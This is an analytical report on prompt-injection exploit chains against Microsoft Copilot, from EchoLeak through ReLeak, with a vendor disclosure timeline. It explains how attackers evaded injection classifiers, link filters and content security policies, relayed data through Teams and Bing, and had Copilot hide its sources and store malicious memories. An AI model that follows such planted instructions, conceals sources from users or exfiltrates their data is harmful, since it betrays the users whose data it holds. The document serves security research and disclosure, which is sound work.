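Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot worked. The resulting exploit chain got past the injection classifier, the link filter and the content security policy, and required no click.

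The attacker can email the victim from any address, and the victim does not need to open the email. Aim Labs got past Microsoft's XPIA classifier by addressing the instructions to the email's recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI.

This worked partly because office emails often ask a colleague to look something up and present it in a certain way. Such a request becomes an attack only when a model with access to private data carries it out, and the wording alone may not reveal the sender's purpose. Aim adds that a good classifier would need many examples of real injections, which are scarce, and that attackers can vary the topic, tone and language. It considers such emails very difficult, but not impossible, to detect.

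#### How the email got into the answer

Once the email was past the classifier, the attack still depended on Copilot retrieving it from among everything else in the victim's mailbox. According to Aim, the email has no effect until the victim asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve it. Goldman instead describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background.

Microsoft does not publish the details of Copilot's search, so Aim assumed a common design in which an embedding model turns each passage and the user's question into vectors, or lists of numbers. The search returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when vectors a and b point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

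An ordinary email covers one subject, so only questions about that subject would retrieve it. Aim gets around this by spreading the attack over many subjects, which it calls "RAG spraying". An attacker can send many emails or one very long email, which the system splits into chunks with a vector for each. Aim used one long email. Each section claimed to be a complete guide to something employees ask about, such as onboarding or taking leave, and then gave the same instructions.

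Aim had also considered a more elaborate method, in which an attacker could in principle use slightly altered copies of one message to cover the whole range of possible questions. In Aim's test of one of OpenAI's embedding models, small changes to the characters in a text could reduce its cosine similarity to the original to 0.7, lower than the similarity between "greeting card messages" and "exploring philosophy of science". Aim still expected a language model to understand the altered text as before. However, Aim could not plan which questions the copies would match, because it did not know which embedding model Copilot used.

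Checkmarx's *EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) Show us That AI Security is Challenging* describes the altered characters as part of the demonstration. Aim presents them as a theory and says it used the simpler guides instead. The guides got Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but Aim does not report how often they worked.

### From a filtered link to a request through Teams

Once Copilot had read the email, the attacker needed a way to get data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, so Aim first tried a link with the data in its URL.

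Copilot's link filter removed links to outside sites when they were written in Markdown's usual form, with the address directly after the link's text. It missed a less common form, in which the address is elsewhere in the answer and a label connects it to the text. The chat interface still displayed these links, so the victim got a working link to the attacker's server.

A filter of this kind is deterministic only if it recognises every link the interface can display. Checkmarx says the case shows how hard it is to build effective controls from a list of patterns to block. Checking the links after the interface had converted the Markdown would probably have avoided this gap, because both forms become the same kind of link. The filter may have been part of Microsoft's fix for Rehberger's chain. He noticed that links no longer appeared after the fix, but Microsoft never explained it.

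At this point Aim's attack still needed the user to click a link. The filter had the same gap for images, which a browser loads automatically, so the researchers had Copilot write an image link instead. But the content security policy stopped the browser from contacting their server.

The policy Microsoft introduced for Bing Chat in 2023 allowed images from four domains. The list Aim published for Copilot has 29 different entries, most of which belong to Microsoft services, and 11 of the entries cover every subdomain of a domain. The researchers looked for a service on an allowed domain that would contact another server for them.

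They first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, which fetches outside content to display on a site. It worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Then they found a service on a Microsoft Teams domain that would fetch any address without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams service passed the request to the attacker's server with the private data in the address.

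Google had made a similar mistake with Bard, where the policy trusted a domain on which outsiders could run their own scripts. With Copilot, the attacker did not need to put anything on the trusted domain, because Microsoft's own service forwarded the data to the attacker's server.

Willison calls the Teams service an open redirect, meaning a page that forwards visitors to any address, but Aim describes a server that makes the request itself. If Aim is right, the victim's computer contacted only Microsoft, and a company monitoring its network would have had little reason to notice. Reddy and Gujral leave open whether the attacker would see a request from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's own internet address.

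Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers attackers so many openings. Unpredictability may explain why the classifier failed, but not the incomplete link filter or the overly broad allow-list, which are ordinary web security mistakes.

#### What the attack could steal

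The planted text instructed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, which is everything in the model's input at that moment. According to Aim, the context included the conversation so far, anything Copilot had retrieved from the company's data, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker did not have to know what the context contained, because the model selected the information.

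The EchoLeak chain Aim published took what was already in Copilot's context, whereas Rehberger's planted text made Copilot run new searches. An attacker using EchoLeak would therefore have depended on what the victim was working on. Some accounts describe a wider reach, and Checkmarx writes that essentially everything Copilot could access was at risk. That was true over time, since any email or file might come up in an answer.

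The victim would have had trouble finding the source of the leak. Copilot normally refers to the documents it used for an answer, but the attacker wrote in the email that its recipient should never mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed that instruction. Slack AI had also left the attacker's message out of its citations, though PromptArmor did not report asking it to. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

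### Four months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Gruss, Microsoft told the researchers their work was "super groundbreaking". Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April, then discovered related security problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finalised the patch that month. The fix was server-side.

Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim published its research. Checkmarx dates the repair to June, perhaps because the advisory appeared then. Gruss counted five months in all and called that very long for a flaw like this. He said it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about a new kind of problem.

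The explanation is only partly convincing. Rehberger had sent Microsoft a complete chain against the same product a year earlier. It also started with an email and ended with data in a web address, so some people at Microsoft must have known the problem well. Still, EchoLeak involved several products, including Teams and SharePoint, and the failed attempt in April suggests that the repair was not simple.

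In line with coordinated disclosure, Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had completely fixed the flaw. Gruss said the company hoped publication would make other vendors with similar weaknesses "wake up".

Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products and was adding further defences, but did not describe them. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips images and the less common form of link from outside content. They also mention reports of new options to keep outside messages away from Copilot. They had no inside knowledge of the product, so it remains unclear which changes stopped the attack. After these changes, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw of this kind in June 2026, which could disclose information to outsiders.

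#### Did anyone else use it?

Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim did not know of any victims either. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* adds that Microsoft published its advisory only for transparency.

Microsoft did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked. It was better able to check than Slack had been, because the zero-click version of EchoLeak sent its final request through a Microsoft service. If Microsoft kept suitable logs of that service, it could have searched them for unusual requests. Those logs would not have shown whether someone had used the one-click version, in which the victim's browser contacted the attacker directly.

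On 14 June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked exploitation of the flaw as "none", according to GCVE's copy of the flaw's public record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). This probably adds little to Microsoft's statement, since CISA would not normally have access to Copilot's logs.

### Why the scores differ

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which counts as high. GCVE lists both scores and their components.

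The assessors agreed on most points. Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the user. They also agreed that it seriously threatened confidentiality and did not affect the availability of the service. They disagreed on two points:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Does the flaw affect systems beyond the vulnerable one ("scope")? | Yes | No |
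| Can the attacker alter data ("integrity")? | To a small extent | No |
| Exploitability part of the score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact part of the score | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Total | 9.3 | 7.5 |

NVD's score is the sum of the two parts, 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. When the scope changes, the formula also multiplies the sum by 1.08, so Microsoft's score is (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or about 9.3. Scope accounts for more of the gap than integrity does, since changing only NVD's answer on scope would have raised its score to 8.6.

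The public record gives no reasons for either choice, and both are defensible. Copilot's flaw exposed mail, files and chats that belong to other Microsoft services, which supports Microsoft's choice on scope. But Copilot already had permission to read all of them, so one could treat Copilot and those services as a single system. On integrity, Microsoft may have considered that the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer.

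Neither score supports Aim's description of the attack as a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity. In security, integrity means nobody has altered the data without permission. EchoLeak copied data without altering it, so "confidentiality" would have been a more accurate word.

These records also fit cloud assistants poorly. In November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft had repaired the flaw on its own servers, the entry still carried an automated estimate of about a 7% chance that someone would exploit it in the near future. That estimate was higher than those for 94% of listed flaws.

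### Was it the first zero-click attack?

Aim's description of EchoLeak as the "first known zero-click AI vulnerability" is wrong as a general claim, because Embrace The Red had described an image leak in Bing Chat two years earlier that sent data out without a click. In July 2023 Rehberger reported a similar leak in Anthropic's chatbot Claude, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. If a user uploaded a hostile file, Claude could put the earlier conversation in an image address. Anthropic fixed this within two weeks by loading such images only after the user clicked a button.

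By June 2024, the same kind of leak had appeared in ChatGPT, Bard, NotebookLM, Amazon Q and the writing assistant Writer.com. *GitHub Copilot Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists these cases and reports another in GitHub's coding assistant.

In its questions and answers, Aim claims more narrowly that EchoLeak is the first zero-click attack on a widely used generative AI product that doesn't depend on specific user behaviour or restrict what the attacker can steal. It acknowledges that earlier attacks had stolen data, but says they either required the user to direct the chatbot to a hostile source or could steal only very limited data.

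The Bing Chat user had to open the attacker's page, and the Claude user had to upload the attacker's file. With EchoLeak, the email arrived uninvited and Copilot found it during an unrelated task. Slack AI had also retrieved a hostile message that the victim had never seen, but that attack needed a click. EchoLeak was more dangerous than these earlier attacks because it combined retrieval of uninvited text with an automatic leak.

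Even the narrower claim is slightly overstated. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that the victim still had to ask Copilot about something the email covered. The long list of guides made such a question likely but not certain.

In June 2025, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine quoted Aim as calling EchoLeak "a novel practical attack" on a language model application. The version of Aim's account now on the website of Cato Networks, the security company that Aim's researchers have since joined, instead calls it "the first practical attack" that adversaries could weaponise. Work on Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Copilot between 2023 and 2024 contradicts the claim that EchoLeak was the first.

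### Is "LLM scope violation" a new kind of flaw?

Aim considers the core of the attack to be an "LLM scope violation", a term it introduced for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company directed Copilot to the company's internal information. Aim argues that this breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

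Aim accepts that EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection but finds that category too broad to guide defences. It compares EchoLeak to buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than fits there. Security engineers identified one type, the stack overflow, and developed a specific protection against it, the stack canary, which is a value placed in memory and checked to see whether an overflow has overwritten it. Aim hopes that a more precise name for attacks like EchoLeak will lead to similarly specific protections.

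Willison thinks the attack is an example of the original prompt injection problem, which is that a model cannot take the source of its tokens into account. He does not think it is a new pattern or needs its own term.

The earlier cases support Willison's view that the pattern is not new. The Slack AI attack fits Aim's definition almost perfectly, because a stranger's message in a public channel directed the model to a key in a private one. The Bing Chat attack does too, because a comment directed the chatbot to other material on the page.

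Aim has a better case that the term is useful. A classifier that checks only whether a text contains instructions will struggle with office email. A system could instead check whether an outside message refers to data beyond itself, and Copilot presumably knows which emails came from outside. But the comparison with stack canaries is weak so far. A canary works because a program can check whether a value in memory has changed, and nobody has an equally simple way to check whether one passage in a model's input has influenced how the model uses another.

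Aim was also selling protection against scope violations. In its account, Aim states that existing public safeguards do not stop them and that it has developed one that does, for Copilot and other assistants, but it gives no test results for that safeguard. Gruss told Goldman that he would be "terrified" if he led a company that was introducing AI agents, and that every Fortune 500 company he knew felt the same. Microsoft confirmed the exploit, but Aim's commercial interest and the lack of test results are reasons to be careful with the broader claims.

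Gruss thinks the basic flaw is that agents process trusted and untrusted data together. In his view, lasting protection requires either models that separate instructions from data more clearly or applications with mandatory controls around the model.

#### Could a customer have prevented it?

Aim contradicts itself on whether administrators could have prevented the attack. In its technical account, it writes that, to the best of its knowledge, no administrator setting could have done so. But on its question-and-answer page about EchoLeak, it attributes the risk to Copilot's default configuration and says companies could label sensitive data to restrict its use or configure Copilot to ignore outside emails.

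Checkmarx agrees that such measures could have reduced the risk before the patch, though they would have made Copilot somewhat less useful. Reddy and Gujral, however, write that Microsoft reportedly added the option to exclude outside messages when it released its patches. If they are right, the technical account may have been accurate when Aim did its research, and the other page may describe the product after it was patched.

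### What the academic case study adds

Many readers know EchoLeak through Reddy and Gujral's paper, published in a symposium series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Reddy and Gujral are academics who took no part in finding the flaw. They state that they used only public information, did not reproduce the attack and ran no experiments. Microsoft's advisory and fix confirm Aim's account, but the paper is not independent confirmation because its description of the chain comes largely from Aim.

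Some of their claims go further than the evidence. They write that Microsoft issued "emergency patches", but the repair took about four months. They also write that prompt injection was largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed breaches in the real world. Several vendors had already fixed working data leaks by then, and EchoLeak itself was not a confirmed breach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates controlled demonstrations from confirmed compromises when grading evidence about attacks on AI agents, and warns against reporting one as the other.

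The paper is more useful on defences. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails out of answers about internal matters unless the user asks for them. They also recommend content security policies without wildcards, which would have forced Microsoft to approve each Teams address separately instead of trusting them all.

A table in the paper rates eight defences against the steps of the attack. The caption calls these ratings theoretical, but the text attributes them to "our tests", which the paper says elsewhere were not run. One rating also conflicts with the text. The paper says EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used outside emails for internal questions, but the table rates limiting Copilot to internal sources by default as ineffective against the zero-click leak. The difference may come from the default's exception for users who ask for outside content, since a request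 for outside mail would let the attacker's email back in.

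## Microsoft Copilot after EchoLeak, 2026: Reprompt and SearchLeak

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak in May 2025. Over the next year and a half, researchers published at least six more sets of attacks that stole data through Microsoft's Copilot assistants. The security company Varonis found three of them, all of which began with a link. Reprompt and CoSnitch targeted the consumer version of Copilot, and SearchLeak targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot. The others used documents or emails, as EchoLeak had. Microsoft has fixed the vulnerabilities behind all of them.

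### Reprompt: a link that supplied the prompt

Copilot Personal is Microsoft's assistant for consumers. Like many AI chat sites, it accepted links that contained a question, and it answered the question as soon as a user opened the link. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes how an attacker could replace the question with instructions. When a victim clicked the link, which led to Microsoft's real Copilot site, Copilot carried out the instructions in the victim's logged-in session.

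Reprompt is closely related to indirect prompt injection, since Copilot again acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. But the text arrived as the user's own message rather than in a web page or an email, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from retrieved data would have followed it. In that respect Reprompt resembles cross-site request forgery, the older browser attack that Rehberger had compared with his ChatGPT plugin chain. Reprompt also has a conventional fix, which is to make Copilot wait until the user has seen the text and pressed Enter.

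Reprompt needed a click, but the victim did not have to ask Copilot anything. With EchoLeak it was the other way round.

Copilot had safeguards against sending data out. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive details from an address before opening it. The researchers got past the refusal by disguising the request as a harmless puzzle. Copilot removed sensitive details only from the first request, so they told it to do everything twice. In one test, it deleted a secret phrase from the first request and sent it in the second. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited this safeguard to keep Copilot fast.

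The attacker's server then replied with new instructions, each asking for another detail. From this point on, Reprompt was an ordinary indirect prompt injection, because Copilot was following text on a page it had opened. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker would take, because the later instructions were not in it.

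Varonis claims that an attacker could steal any amount or type of data. Its demonstration collected the user's name, local time and location, what Copilot had learned about them, and a summary of their last conversation. An attacker could have taken only data that Copilot Personal could access, and Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

Varonis reported the Reprompt flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) covered the details on 14 January. Varonis gives no severity score for Reprompt and does not say whether anyone had exploited it.

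### CoSnitch: another link into the same product

In December 2025, before the Reprompt patch, Varonis reported another one-click exploit chain in Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that the researchers found it by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt without the user's consent, then following up on each answer. In its explanations, Copilot mentioned an undocumented link setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it. The setting worked when the researchers tried it.

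By then, an ordinary link only filled in the text and left the user to press Enter, whereas in Varonis' account of Reprompt, the same sort of link ran the text immediately. Microsoft may have changed this in response to the first report, but if so, it missed the undocumented setting.

Once the prompt was running, Copilot could search services the victim had connected to it, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. It then opened a web address that contained the results. In one test, it retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. The attack could steal company data only where people had connected work accounts to their personal assistant, although Varonis describes it as stealing data "from enterprises".

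Microsoft patched CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report. The United Nations University lists it as CVE-2026-24301 with a CVSS score of 8.8. Varonis saw no evidence that attackers had used it. Both CoSnitch and Reprompt sent data out by having Copilot open a web page, so the January patch probably did not fully close that exfiltration channel.

### SearchLeak: one click into company data

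SearchLeak used the same entry point in the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, where employees look for company emails, meetings and files. Varonis had expected stronger safeguards in the enterprise product and was surprised that the attack worked.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an exploit chain that combines three weaknesses. When the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot treats the search text in the link as instructions. It searches the victim's mailbox and includes what it finds in the address of an image in its answer.

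Microsoft's safeguard against such images wrapped Copilot's answer so that the browser would show any web code as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, and the safeguard wrapped the answer only once it was complete. By then, the browser had already requested the image. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

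The content security policy should still have stopped the request from reaching the attacker, but it allowed images from Bing. Bing's image search can fetch a picture from a web address the user provides and look for similar ones. The victim's browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. The policy applied only to the browser's requests, so it couldn't block the one from Bing's servers.

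An injection classifier that inspected retrieved emails and files would have found nothing, because the hostile text was in the search query. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out that phishing link filters were also unlikely to help, because the link led to Microsoft.

In Varonis' worked example, the attack extracts the subject line of one email. That can be enough to get into another account, since some services put login codes there. Varonis lists much more that an attacker might have taken, including meeting notes, salary data and acquisition plans. This is plausible because Copilot searches all of these with the victim's permissions, but the example does not show how much data an attacker could have extracted with one click.

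#### Severity and repair

Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated the flaw critical, but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5. The NVD gave it 7.5, the same score it had given EchoLeak. Under the CVSS formula, adding a user interaction requirement to the NVD's assessment of EchoLeak lowers the score to 6.5, so the two assessors may have disagreed about whether the victim's click counted as user interaction.

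Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers by early June, before Varonis published on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of exploitation at that time and advised companies to limit which data stores Copilot can read.

Varonis does not say which of the three weaknesses Microsoft fixed. The chain needed all three, so fixing any one would have stopped it but left the other two for someone else to use. Varonis recommended that companies sanitize an AI's output as the browser displays it, not afterwards, and check every domain on an allow-list for services that fetch user-supplied URLs.

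#### Did SearchLeak build on EchoLeak?

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both ended with a trusted Microsoft service fetching an outside address for the attacker. The service belonged to Teams in EchoLeak and to Bing in SearchLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) had listed the image domains Copilot allowed, including Bing, a year before SearchLeak became public, so anyone looking for another relay could have started there.

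Published evidence indicates that the weakness recurred, but not that Varonis drew on EchoLeak to find SearchLeak. The Next Web describes the two discoveries as independent. Varonis's researchers knew of EchoLeak by January 2026, because they contrasted it with Reprompt, but they do not mention it in their account of SearchLeak. They trace the link technique to Reprompt, and in the Reprompt account they credit earlier work by Tenable on ChatGPT and by LayerX on Perplexity. They describe the Bing weakness as an example of server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a company's server to request an address the outsider chooses. Web security researchers had known about that problem for more than a decade.

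It is more informative about Microsoft, which had the EchoLeak report in January 2025 and knew every service on its own list. Checking those services for the same fault might have revealed the one in Bing, but it is not publicly known whether Microsoft did this.

### Planted text in Office documents

Two other researchers attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot through documents, which is indirect prompt injection in the strict sense.

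Adam Logue hid instructions as white text in an Excel spreadsheet. When a user asked Copilot to summarise it, Copilot fetched the user's recent emails instead. It then drew a diagram that looked like a login button and put the encoded emails in the button's link, according to daily.dev's summary of his post. Copilot could draw this because it supports Mermaid, a notation that turns text into diagrams. The attack required one click from the user, much like the false login message in the Slack AI case.

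Logue reported it on 15 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 26 September, 42 days later, according to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. The fix made such diagrams unclickable. Logue received no bounty because Microsoft's reward programme did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot at the time.

#### Copirate 365

In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger demonstrates an attack in which the victim opens a Word document shared by the attacker and types a greeting to Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document then make Copilot search the victim's mailbox for a particular email and send its contents to the attacker, with no further click from the victim. Rehberger also demonstrated the leak in Excel.

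The attack sent data out through Copilot's previews of web pages it had written, a new feature that Rehberger first noticed in September or October 2025, after the EchoLeak repair. The preview removed ordinary image tags, but a page's style sheet can also load files from other servers, including fonts. The content security policy was looser for fonts than for images, and let the browser contact Rehberger's server. Users normally saw the page's code first and had to switch to the preview, but the planted text could tell Copilot to open it.

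He also found that the policy varied between Copilot applications such as Word, Excel and SharePoint, so a fix tested in one might not hold in another. Some of the lists included test systems, and some entries contained what looked like employees' usernames. He concluded that companies could not rely on the policy as a security boundary in Copilot.

Rehberger then made the attack persistent. Microsoft had added a memory feature to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and switched it on by default. Rehberger got Copilot to store an instruction in memory when the user answered a harmless question about a document, using delayed tool invocation, a technique he had earlier used against Gemini. From then on, Copilot leaked any password or code the user typed into it, even in new conversations. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory left no entries in the audit log, so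 a company investigating such an attack would have lacked an obvious source of evidence.

Rehberger reported the leak on 16 October 2025. Microsoft fixed the memory attack in December. It fixed the leak, tracked as CVE-2026-24299, on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the report. Microsoft paid a bounty this time.

The December fixes also covered memory in the consumer Copilot, where Rehberger had planted false memories through an uploaded file. That same month, Varonis reported that a web page could also plant them, as part of CoSnitch, but Microsoft didn't patch that flaw until August. Rehberger suspected that Microsoft had mainly added filters and trained the model to resist, which would help explain why a similar attack worked from a web page.

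Neither Copirate 365 nor SearchLeak used EchoLeak's unusual link format or its Teams relay, so Microsoft's fixes for those two steps may well have remained effective. But they could not cover a preview feature that Rehberger noticed only months later, and they did not stop Copilot from following instructions in a document. Rehberger doubted that Copilot had yet adopted a check like OpenAI's, which lets an assistant automatically open only addresses already known to be public.

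### ReLeak: email again

On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, they start with an unopened email that Copilot retrieves during an ordinary request. The email's instructions again got past Microsoft's defences against injection.

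AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the chains sent data out in different ways, through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. It adds that a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed. Check Point had found a comparable gap in ChatGPT's code environment earlier in the year.

The image route went through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). Microsoft patched the three chains on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, the first more than three months after the SearchLeak fix. Microsoft had apparently left a way to relay data through Bing, either because it had repaired a different part of SearchLeak or because it had closed only one of several Bing services that could relay the data.

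Cato knew of no affected customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as concluding that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems and gains from a bleak assessment. But an unopened email could still make Copilot send out company data through a trusted Microsoft service at least 16 months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

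## Whether publication produced fixes

Vendors fixed most of the well-documented exploit chains before the details became public. The table groups 18 cases by whether the vendor fixed the problem before publication, fixed it within days of publication, or refused for months and then fixed only part of it.

| Order of events | Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
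| Fixed first | Bing Chat | 8 Apr 2023 | By 15 Jun 2023 | Jun 2023 | Allowed images from four Bing domains only |
| Fixed first | Claude | 12 Jul 2023 | 26 Jul 2023 | After the fix | Loaded images only after a click |
| Fixed first | Azure AI Playground | 24 Jul 2023 | 13 Sep 2023 | After the fix | Stopped displaying Markdown images |
| Fixed first | Vertex AI | 30 Aug 2023 | By 19 Oct 2023 | After the fix | Stopped displaying images and links |
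| Fixed first | Bard | 19 Sep 2023 | By 19 Oct 2023 | After the fix | Probably filtered image addresses |
| Fixed first | Microsoft 365 Copilot, ASCII smuggling | 10 Feb 2024 (full chain) | By 2 Jul 2024 | 26 Aug 2024 | Apparently stopped displaying links |
| Fixed first | EchoLeak | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 11 Jun 2025 | Not stated |
| Fixed first | Gemini, calendar invitations | 22 Feb 2025 | Before Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | Added confirmations, improved filters |
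| Fixed first | GeminiJack | Jun 2025 | By Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Not stated |
| Fixed first | ShadowLeak | 18 Jun 2025 | Early Aug 2025 | 18 Sep 2025 | Probably barred ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses |
| Fixed first | Gemini, phone notifications | 17 Aug 2025 | By 14 Nov 2025 | Jun 2026 | Improved a classifier |
| Fixed first | Reprompt | 31 Aug 2025 | 13 Jan 2026 | About 14 Jan 2026 | Not stated |
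| Fixed first | ZombieAgent | 26 Sep 2025 | 16 Dec 2025 | 8 Jan 2026 | Not stated |
| Fixed first | SearchLeak | Not public | Early Jun 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | Not stated |
| Fixed within days | NotebookLM | 4 Dec 2023 | 18 Apr 2024 | Mid-Apr 2024 | Not stated |
| Fixed within days | Google AI Studio | 2024 | Early Aug 2024 | Public complaint a day earlier, details later | Displayed image tags as plain text |
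| Fixed within days | Slack AI | 14 Aug 2024 | 20 or 21 Aug 2024 | 20 Aug 2024 | Not stated |
| Refused, then partly fixed | ChatGPT image leak | 9 Apr 2023 | Partly, Dec 2023 | From Apr 2023 | Checked image addresses, in the web app only |

### Private reports and public pressure

In 14 of the 18 cases the fix came before publication, so a private report was often enough. Google gave one of the quickest responses, about a security flaw that Johann Rehberger found in Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications. Google confirmed the flaw in 22 minutes, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. Rehberger thinks the fix was in place some weeks before he asked about it in October. The flaw was fairly minor because Vertex AI had no feature that could bring in outside content, so an attacker had to rely on users pasting it in.

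Publication could still put some pressure on a vendor to fix a flaw beforehand, because vendors usually know it is coming. Google said it had sped up its defences in preparation for the calendar study. It also asked Tenable for more time as the planned publication date for the search history flaw approached.

The evidence that publication itself prompted fixes is strongest where a vendor had stalled. Google left the NotebookLM leak open for 132 days, then fixed it about four days after Rehberger's post. If the fix had been equally likely to come on any of those roughly 136 days, the chance of it coming in the last four would have been about 3%. AI Studio followed the same pattern, with a fix within a day of a public complaint. Slack reversed its position most clearly, telling PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient and then releasing a patch within two days.

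ChatGPT's fix took much longer. Willison (2023) noted OpenAI's partial fix on 21 December, more than eight months after Rehberger's report. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* attributes the fix to his public disclosure and says OpenAI had not responded when he tried to report the flaw. The second claim is wrong. Rehberger describes lengthy discussions with OpenAI in April 2023, and the company's decision was "won't fix". Because OpenAI had considered the problem and decided not to fix it, public pressure is a more likely reason for the change than the discovery of a missed report. But if public pressure did lead to the fix, it took eight months of demonstrations, and OpenAI had added riskier features in the meantime.

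Years of publicity also do not seem to have made Microsoft fix these flaws faster. In 2023, Microsoft took 68 days to fix Bing Chat and 51 to fix Azure AI Playground. The 2024 Copilot chain took 143 days and EchoLeak about four months. Reprompt took 135 days, going by the dates in Red Hot Cyber. CoSnitch, the later attack on the consumer Copilot, took about eight months, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. Microsoft did fix Adam Logue's diagram attack in 42 days. The newer chains often involved several products, so part of the slowdown is probably because they were harder to fix.

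All these figures come from a biased sample. Researchers who practise coordinated disclosure wait for a fix before they publish, and this alone produces many published flaws that vendors had already fixed. A flaw that a vendor ignores may never be published, because the researcher gives up or decides that publishing is too dangerous. Both effects make private reporting look more successful than it is, and there is no way to tell by how much. Vendors also find and repair flaws without telling anyone, so those are missing from the sample too.

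### Flaws published without a fix

Rehberger's almost daily disclosures in August 2025 are less affected by this bias because he included flaws that vendors had not fixed. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says the series was meant to raise awareness and to encourage "accountability and timely action" where vendors were unresponsive. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, most about coding assistants such as Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules.

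Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 of Rehberger's reports. Vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but in "an alarming number of cases" they missed Rehberger's deadline of 90 or 120 days. Willison thought the flaws they left unfixed were mostly ones they couldn't fix without making the product much less useful. A chatbot can stop loading outside images with little harm, but a coding assistant is much less useful if it can't run commands or reach the internet. Google later listed data theft and code execution through its coding tool Antigravity as known issues. It said it was working on them, but it would not pay for further reports.

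The series therefore suggests that private reports fail more often than the table implies, at least for coding tools. It is weaker evidence on whether publication then helps. Testing that would require following the unfixed flaws for some months and comparing them with similar unpublicised ones, but the wrap-up lists only the posts.

In one of the posts, on 1 August, Rehberger described a way around ChatGPT's image check that he had reported in October 2024. He had asked OpenAI about it several times in the preceding month and received no update, so he published but withheld the exact planted text. OpenAI strengthened the check at around that time, but the post may not have prompted this, since Rehberger had noticed changes to the check before he posted, according to Embrace The Red. He had also presented ways around the check at a conference in 2024. Tenable (2025) reported another on 10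 December 2024 and published it while OpenAI still had no fix in place. If publicity prompted OpenAI to act, it took several disclosures.

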